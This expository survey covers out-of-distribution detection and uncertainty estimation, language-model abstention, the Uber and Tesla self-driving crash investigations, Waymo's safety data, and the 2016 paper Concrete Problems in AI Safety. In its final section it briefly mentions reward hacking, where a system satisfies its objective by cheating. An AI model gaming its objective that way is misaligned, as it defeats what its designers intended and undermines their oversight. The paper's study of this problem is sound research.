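The average prediction is 50% for each digit in both of the top rows, so a user who saw only the average could not tell the rows apart. When both members give each digit a probability of about 50%, the digit is probably smudged. When each member gives a high probability to a different digit, they have probably learned different rules that agree on the training data but disagree on this input.

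The bottom row shows a weakness of the method. If the picture is actually a letter and both members classify it as a 1 with high confidence, the calculated uncertainty of both kinds is almost zero. Networks with the same design and training data often learn the same shortcuts, and comparing their predictions cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

### Generative models and house numbers

Generative models seemed to offer a more direct solution. A generative model learns the probability distribution of the training pictures without needing labels, and some kinds can calculate how likely any new picture is. A picture from outside that distribution ought to get a low likelihood.

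In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of subjects such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Likelihood is usually reported in bits per pixel value, with fewer bits meaning higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10's own test images.

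That difference is enormous. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap comes to

(3.46 − 2.39) × 3,072 ≈ 3,300 bits

which makes a typical house number about 2^3300 times as likely, according to the model, as a typical picture of the kind it trained on. The same thing happened with other kinds of generative model and other pairs of datasets, though not in both directions. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood, as it should.

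A model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, and a biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody would expect to see it, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads, and together these have nearly all the probability. Similarly, house numbers have smoother surfaces and less contrast than CIFAR-10's photographs, so their pixel values lie closer to the middle of the range that the model has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues found that lowering a picture's contrast was enough to raise its likelihood. A high likelihood therefore doesn't mean that a picture resembles the training data, and a detector has to test whether a picture is typical, which is harder to define.

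### Uncertainty under growing shift

By 2019 there were many methods for estimating uncertainty, and most papers had tested them on data similar to the training data or on a few unrelated datasets. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues, compared the main methods on images, text, and ad-click records. It applied corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the images, at five strengths, to test how each method performed as the distribution shift grew.

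As the corruptions got stronger, accuracy fell faster than confidence for every method, so calibration got worse and the confidence scores did not adequately warn users of errors. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the ordinary test set, but several other methods were better calibrated as the shift increased. Good calibration on the ordinary test set was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data.

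Deep ensembles performed best on most of the tests, and about five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. More elaborate Bayesian methods did well on handwritten digits but were hard to apply to larger datasets. Ensembles still became overconfident under strong corruption, but they did so at higher levels of corruption than the other methods and to a lesser degree.

### Near and far inputs in OpenOOD

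Researchers long chose their own unfamiliar pictures to test OOD detection, which made results hard to compare. The OpenOOD benchmark, released in 2022 and extended since, fixes the datasets and divides them into two groups. Near-OOD pictures show new categories that resemble the known ones, and far-OOD pictures differ more obviously. For a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories of the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that people checked to make sure they show none of the 1,000 categories. The far sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

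Xu and colleagues report one of the best recent results, with a detector based on CLIP. Because CLIP compares pictures with text, a developer can give it labels for things outside the 1,000 categories. The detector adds 2,000 such "negative" texts, picked from a dictionary because they match pictures of the known categories poorly, and calculates

S(x) = F / (F + N)

where F sums exp(similarity / τ) over the familiar labels, N does the same over the negative texts, and τ is a temperature. This comes close to giving the softmax a "none of these" option, split into thousands of parts. When a picture gets a very low score, the detector also turns it into an artificial text embedding and adds that to the list for later pictures.

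With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the results per 1,000 pictures are:

| Pictures | Group | Accepted as familiar | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | Familiar | 950 | 50 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 700 | 300 |
| NINCO | Near | 609 | 391 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 323 | 677 |
| Textures | Far | 182 | 818 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 4 | 996 |

The detector is nearly perfect on iNaturalist but misses most of the unfamiliar pictures in both near sets. On NINCO it wrongly accepts 609 out of 1,000. Its AUC there, 0.84, makes it look much better because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject far too many familiar pictures.

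*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gets similar numbers with a quite different method. It splits a picture's features into six parts, classifies each part separately and checks whether the combination of labels occurred in the training data. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea gets 53% confidence from an ordinary classifier and 21% from the new method. The ordinary classifier relies only on the dog. The new detector, built on DINOv2, wrongly accepts 577 of 1,000 pictures from NINCO and 184 of 1,000 from Textures. The similar results from two unrelated methods suggest that the difficulty lies in pictures that resemble the training data, not in a flaw of one detector.

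There are two reasons to read Xu and colleagues' figures with some caution. First, much of the performance comes from the artificial embeddings, which lowered wrong acceptances from 24.1% to 14.0% on an older set of four datasets but can accumulate only where unfamiliar pictures turn up. Second, CLIP's training pictures probably include most of the things in NINCO, so the detector has to recognize that something is missing from a list of categories, which is easier than recognizing something it has never seen.

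### Distances and training objectives

Many detectors look at a network's internal features instead of its probabilities. The Mahalanobis detector describes each category by its average feature vector μ_c and measures how far a new picture's features φ(x) lie from the nearest one:

d(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ records how much familiar pictures vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. This method assumes that the features of a category form a single rounded cloud, and it works poorly when they do not. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training pictures, but it has to store the training pictures' features. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose an intermediate method that divides each category's training pictures into clusters, records the lowest and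 highest value of every internal measurement in each cluster, and counts how many of a new picture's values fall outside these ranges.

Another option is to change the training loss. Cross-entropy does not train a network to allow for unknown categories, so a different loss might work better. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares cross-entropy with three other losses on the same network, a ResNet-18. Prototype loss pulls pictures towards a central point for their category, triplet loss pulls pictures of the same category together and pushes others away, and average-precision loss rewards ranking the members of a category above everything else. The table shows averages over five runs on 200 ImageNet categories.

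| Training objective | Accuracy on familiar pictures | AUC, near | AUC, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Average precision | 86.7% | 0.825 | 0.905 |
| Prototype | 86.1% | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| Triplet | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |

The ordinary loss was best here, and on CIFAR-100 it had the best near score and almost the best far score. On CIFAR-10, triplet and average-precision loss were slightly ahead. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Genç and colleagues paired each loss with a type of score that suits it, such as distance for triplet loss. They also used only one network design and reported no false acceptance rates. The results are still a reason not to assume that a loss designed to form tidy clusters will make unknown categories easier to detect.

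In outlier exposure, developers instead add an outside collection of pictures to the training data and reward the network for spreading its probability evenly across the known categories on these pictures. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this can help a lot, but they warn that the outside collection may not resemble what the network encounters later and that accommodating so many outliers can lower accuracy on familiar pictures. They also note that detectors added after training tend to stop improving when the new categories resemble the known ones. Their own method makes artificial outliers by blending the internal features of two known categories, on the theory that pictures from similar new categories lie somewhere between them.

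### Whether the benchmarks predict performance in use

A detector that does well on photographs of everyday objects may fail on a hospital's or a factory's pictures. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested 22 existing detectors and their own on everyday photographs (OpenOOD), medical images, and industrial pictures of products such as almonds and wheat. These are the average AUCs for five of them:

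| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| Mahalanobis, improved version | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, tuned on unfamiliar pictures | 0.748 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Krumpl and colleagues' own | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

On video from inside the body, the maximum-softmax baseline had an AUC of 0.400, so the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar pictures than familiar ones. The detector tuned on unfamiliar pictures was the best on medical images but hardly better than chance on ImageNet, with an AUC of 0.544. The best layer for detecting unfamiliar pictures differs between tasks, and tuning on one kind of outlier can pick the wrong layer for another. Krumpl and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by combining features from early and late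 layers. Their detector did well in every test with one setting, though the result needs independent confirmation.

Even when the 1,000 categories are the same, a detector's results can depend heavily on the network. The energy score has an average AUC of 0.915 in a comparison by Xu and colleagues but 0.417 in one by Krumpl and colleagues, who used a different network and partly different test sets. A hospital that picks a detector from a published ranking therefore has little assurance that the detector will work with its own classifier.

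The standard tests also leave out ordinary distribution shift. Their familiar pictures come from the same source as the training data, while in use a familiar object may appear in fog or in a drawing. Dai and colleagues repeated their test after adding such pictures, including ones from ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, to the familiar set. Accepting 95% of this broader set requires a lower threshold, which lets in more unfamiliar pictures. The share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted rose from 57.7% to 71.4% on NINCO, from 18.4% to 47.4% on Textures, and from 38.7% to 55.7% on average across all five datasets. The detector had apparently been responding partly to changes in style or quality rather than to new categories.

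Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare too, so most of the inputs a detector rejects may be familiar ones. A test with thousands of unfamiliar inputs hides this problem. Suppose an operator processes 10,000 pictures a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar and as hard to detect as NINCO's. Xu and colleagues' detector would reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures and 39 of the unfamiliar ones. Staff would have to look through 534 rejected pictures to find those 39, and the detector would miss the other 61. If the unfamiliar pictures were as easy to detect as those in Textures, staff would find 82 of them among 577 rejections.

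A more basic objection is that users care about wrong answers, whatever their cause. When the classifier would get a familiar picture wrong, the benchmarks still count accepting it as a success and rejecting it as a mistake, even though rejecting it would prevent an error. A more useful test for a clinic would measure how many errors remain among the accepted pictures and how many pictures staff have to check by hand. The benchmarks are still useful for exposing weak detectors, since a detector that misses most of the pictures in NINCO is unlikely to catch a rare disease that resembles a common one.

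### Language models that should decline to answer

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for language models, which have trained on so much text that it is rarely clear which questions are new to them. Unlike image classifiers, they can also write "I don't know". Users need to know whether the model should answer at all.

Ensembles have a fairly direct counterpart in language models. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in their test of calibration, and calculated the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers say Paris and three say Lyon, the entropy is 0.88 bits. High entropy often meant that the model was making something up, and the method did better than simpler measures based on the probabilities of individual words.

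It also has the weakness of ensembles, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero. And since all the samples come from one model, they cannot be used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model asked to name any French city may give ten different answers without being ignorant of anything.

Other questions have no right answer, perhaps because they rest on a false premise or leave out something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures may be out of date, but the result is a reason not to expect that a more capable model will automatically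 decline when it should.

Part of the cause may be how developers score their models. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never costs anything. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects

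p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should decline, while one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6. The rule works only if the model can estimate p, so a model that is confident about a question it has misunderstood will still answer it.

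## The Uber test-car death of March 2018

Shortly before ten at night on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing the label it gave her and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down.

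The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the software, the operator and Uber's management. A technical attachment, *Vehicle Automation Report*, focuses on the software.

### The last six seconds

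The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Uber's software combined their data to detect objects, classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predict where it would go. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

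| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
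| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then withheld braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

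### Why the software did not predict the crossing

The simplest way to predict where a moving object will be is

future position = current position + velocity × time

The system has to calculate a person's velocity using earlier sightings. If she was 0.7 metres further left half a second ago, she is moving right at 1.4 metres per second and will be 4.2 metres further right in three seconds. With only one sighting, her velocity is unknown.

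Uber's software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Each time Herzberg's label switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", the software therefore treated her as a new object. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned a goal to most kinds of object. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. When the label held steady for a moment, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had a little history to use, but it combined this with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

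The correct label might not have been enough either. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

If the program had kept the object's earlier positions, it would have had evidence of something moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever the label. This could be fixed without a better classifier. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

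The situation was also foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely saw pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

### The delay in braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

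If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car sounded the alarm and began to slow gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference in Tempe. If braking builds up at 5 metres per second cubed from the moment of the emergency, the speed lost in 1.2 seconds is about

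½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph

The car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20, removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. With those changes, and braking still capped at 7 metres per second squared, a similar calculation gives an impact at about 27 mph, with about half the energy of the actual impact. Preventing the crash would have required an earlier prediction or harder braking.

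The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to work for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

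### The operator and the company

The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

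The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The operator's distraction does not excuse the design, because Uber relied on her for the situations its software could not handle. People are poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they become less attentive as the system gets more reliable. Uber had evidence of this, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in the eleven months to February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from the cameras facing them. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one.

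### What the investigation says about learned perception

The investigators found that the software's labels were wrong and unstable, but did not explain why. They wrote in general terms that self-driving systems rely on machine learning, but did not describe the network that produced the labels, its training examples or the confidence it assigned to each label.

One passage says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, NTSB investigators explain that the software could recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross there. If so, the missing crosswalk explains why the software mispredicted her path, but not why it mislabeled her. People pushing bicycles may have been rare in the training data, which would make this a case of distribution shift, but nobody has published evidence that they were.

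The crash is also a poor example of a failed image classifier, because according to the records the labels came from radar and lidar, and Herzberg became visible in the forward video only about two seconds before the impact. Better uncertainty estimates could have helped only if the rest of the software had used them. The constant relabelling was already a sign of uncertainty, and the software responded by discarding the information that did not depend on the label.

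Stable labels, a preserved movement history, a working backup brake or an attentive operator might each have prevented the death, so it would be wrong to blame a neural network alone.

### The Tesla crash in Florida

Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system sold to the public, steered and controlled the speed, but the driver had to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither its collision warning nor its emergency braking activated. Unlike Uber's software, which detected Herzberg but mishandled the detection, the Tesla did not respond to the truck at all.

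The human backup failed in both crashes. The Tesla driver could have seen the truck for at least ten seconds. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. At highway speed, one to five minutes could pass before the software first warned him to hold the wheel. The manual said to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software allowed it on this road, which had ordinary junctions.

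NTSB investigators blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation, and said that Autopilot's design had allowed this overreliance. They reached almost the same conclusion about a later Tesla crash with a truck at Delray Beach, Florida, where they also criticized Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

### Recommendations and redundancy

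After the Tempe crash, the board asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require a safety plan from every company testing self-driving cars and to evaluate the plans. At the time, 16 companies had submitted plans voluntarily, while California alone had given testing permits to 62. The board also asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests, and Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety risks. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the board closed the request to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought the self-driving unit. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gives outsiders some data but does not check a car's safety before it goes on the road.

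Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and on the case it had most reason to fix.

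Redundancy requires more than additional sensors. The Tempe car had three kinds, which help when one can detect what another misses, as lidar can in the dark. But all three fed the same prediction software, so a fault there could cancel that benefit. A separate braking system can still act when the main software is wrong, provided the two do not fail for the same reason.

### Driverless services in 2025 and 2026

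Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. The best evidence on their safety comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%).

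The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo funded it and employed its authors. The crash reports are public, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. The crash figures for human drivers need adjusting because people do not report every minor crash. Such adjustments could change the percentages but are unlikely to account for differences this large.

The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American roads see roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average only about 0.7 over the distance Waymo covered. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and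 the car pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with unusual situations too. In May 2025 the company issued a software recall for more than 1,200 of them after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it issued another because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such cases, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Passing a school bus illegally does not count as a crash unless the car hits someone, so a low crash rate does not rule out this kind of dangerous driving.

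The same month, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Uber's 2018 software would not have braked hard if it could not prevent the collision. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been driving cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

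## The 2016 paper that made these problems part of AI safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley argued that accidents with ordinary machine learning systems belonged in the field of AI safety. They listed five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. One was distribution shift, which causes many failures of image classifiers. Another was safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing serious harm.

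### Accidents without superintelligence

Public debate about AI accidents at the time centred on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. Amodei and colleagues did not dismiss these scenarios, but they thought that relying on them led to imprecise speculation and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. They expected the problems of present systems to matter more as AI became more capable, so work on these problems would be useful whether or not the extreme scenarios ever happened.

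"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building a machine learning system. This excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also treats fairness and security as separate, though overlapping, topics, so its list of problems does not cover the unequal error rates of face classifiers or most work on adversarial examples.

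"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by cause. The designer may choose an objective that doesn't penalize harmful side effects or that a system can satisfy by cheating (reward hacking), or may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often (scalable oversight). In distribution shift and safe exploration, the objective is right and the harm comes from how the system learns. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which might use methods on a factory floor that were safe only in the office where it learned them (distribution shift), or try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).

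### Estimating the error in a new place

Speech recognition systems trained on clear recordings do badly on noisy ones, and some of the paper's authors had seen such systems assign high confidence to wrong transcriptions. The paper sets two requirements for a model trained on one distribution, p0, and used on another, p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. A model can meet the second requirement even on data too strange for it to be accurate.

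Both demands are hard to meet because developers usually have many labelled examples from p0 and few or none from p*. One way forward is to assume what statisticians call covariate shift:

p0(y | x) = p*(y | x)

The mix of inputs x may change, but the chance that a given input has the label y stays the same. A new hospital may have more elderly patients, for example, but an X-ray that counts as pneumonia at the old hospital also does at the new one.

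Under this assumption, developers can estimate the error in the new place without any new labels. They give each labelled example an importance weight,

w(x) = p*(x) / p0(x)

and calculate the weighted average of the classifier's mistakes:

estimated Err(p*) = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) · 1[h(x_i) ≠ y_i]

A mistake on a picture that is ten times as common in the new place counts ten times.

Take again the classifier that errs on 2% of daylight pictures and 40% of night pictures. Only 50 of the 1,000 test pictures show night, but half of the pictures in use will. Each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each daylight picture gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. If the classifier misclassifies 19 daylight and 20 night pictures, its ordinary test error is 3.9%. The weighted estimate is

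(19 × 0.53 + 20 × 10) / 1,000 ≈ 21%

which is the error that users will see. Developers can apply the same weights to the training loss, so that the network learns more from the pictures that will be common later.

### When one picture decides the result

Importance weighting gives unreliable estimates when the new kind of input was very rare in the old data. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pictures includes only one taken at night, but half of the pictures the system sees in use show night scenes. The night picture gets a weight of 500, and each daylight picture gets about 0.5. Mistakes on daylight pictures together add about one percentage point to the estimated error rate, while a mistake on the night picture adds 50.

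| Night pictures in the test set | Misclassified night pictures | Estimated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 2 | 101% |

The true error is still 21%, and none of these estimates is close to it. About 37% of random test sets of this size contain no night pictures, and for these the estimate is near 1% however badly the classifier does at night. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For a test set with one night picture it is about 4, so 1,000 labelled pictures give about as much information as four drawn from the new place.

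Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the estimate can be very large or even infinite unless p0 and p* are close. Weighted training has the same weakness. The single night picture would count as much as the other 999 combined, and a large network could memorize it.

Developers also need good models of p0(x) and p*(x) to calculate the weights. Such models are hard to build for images. Researchers found, for example, that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

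### Silent failure

Nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption without labels from the new setting. If the assumption is false, the calculation still produces a number, and nothing indicates that the number is wrong.

Suppose the X-rays at two hospitals look alike, so that every weight is 1. The hospital that supplied the training data labels doubtful cases as pneumonia, as Mount Sinai's software did, and the new hospital labels them as healthy. Doubtful cases make up 10% of the X-rays. If the network labels all of them as pneumonia and makes mistakes on another 5% of X-rays, the estimated error at the new hospital is 5%, but the actual error is 15%.

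This worried Amodei and colleagues because many safeguards work only if the network indicates when it is uncertain. If a hospital sends only uncertain cases to a doctor, nobody reviews a wrong diagnosis that the network made with high confidence. An agent that controls machinery could do more damage. In one of the paper's examples, an agent overloads a power grid because it confidently and wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. A safety check can fail in the same way if it relies on a learned component, such as a vision system that judges whether a robot's path is clear.

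The paper also discusses methods that need weaker assumptions. One of them estimates only how often a model is wrong, using unlabelled data. A simplified example with three yes-or-no classifiers, A, B and C, shows how this is possible. If their errors are independent, two classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on a share of inputs equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose that classifiers A and B agree on 74% of inputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. This method needs no labels, but classifiers that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make the accuracy estimates too high.

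A model that recognizes a problem also needs a useful way to respond. It can ask a person, but there may not be time. For example, Uber's software first registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that the model switch to a cautious policy prepared in advance, or gather more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well.

### Learning by trial and error

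An image classifier's mistakes during training harm nobody, because it learns from existing labelled pictures. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. To find better actions, it has to try some whose results it cannot predict. A bad choice in a video game loses points, but a robot helicopter can crash, and a program running an industrial plant can damage it. Some mistakes leave the agent in a situation it cannot get out of.

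Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid such mistakes. One of them, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε. Suppose a robot works beside a drop, one of its four possible moves takes it over the edge, and ε is 10%. Random moves alone then give it a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. The chance that it falls within 100 steps is

1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92%

even if it has already learned that the edge is dangerous. More systematic exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that occasionally moves at random.

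Designers can program in a rule against a known danger, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. For harder cases, Amodei and colleagues describe six approaches:

- Risk-sensitive objectives: the agent aims for something other than the highest average reward. A risky route that earns 12 points 99% of the time and loses 100 points otherwise has an average of 10.9, so an ordinary agent prefers it to a safe route worth 10. An agent that maximizes its worst result takes the safe route.
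- Demonstrations: the agent starts by imitating an expert and strays only a limited distance from what the expert did.
- Simulation: the agent makes its dangerous mistakes in a simulator and explores more cautiously in the real world. No simulator captures every complex situation, so some real exploration will probably remain.
- Bounded exploration: the agent may do anything within a region where people can limit or repair the damage. A small drone high above the ground leaves time for a rescue.
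- A trusted policy: the agent may take only actions from which a known safe controller could recover. It may dive if the controller could still pull out in time.
- Human oversight: the agent asks a person before it does anything risky. It may need to ask too often or too quickly for people to keep up, and it has to recognize which actions are risky.

Most of these approaches require someone to already know a good deal about the dangers to build the simulator, mark out the safe region or design the trusted controller. They are therefore likely to help least in unfamiliar surroundings, where an agent has the most to learn.

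### Older research under a new label

Neither problem was new in 2016. The work that Amodei and colleagues cite on distribution shift and related questions includes a 1949 statistics paper on estimating one equation in a larger system and a 1988 survey of ways to detect changes in signals. A book on distribution shift, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, appeared in 2009, two years before Torralba and Efros published their study of dataset bias. Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, and researchers had published two surveys of it by 2015.

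"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" grouped these problems with reward hacking and the oversight of more capable systems under the label of AI safety. Researchers then began to build shared tests for them as AI safety problems, citing the 2016 paper, though some of this work would probably have happened without it.

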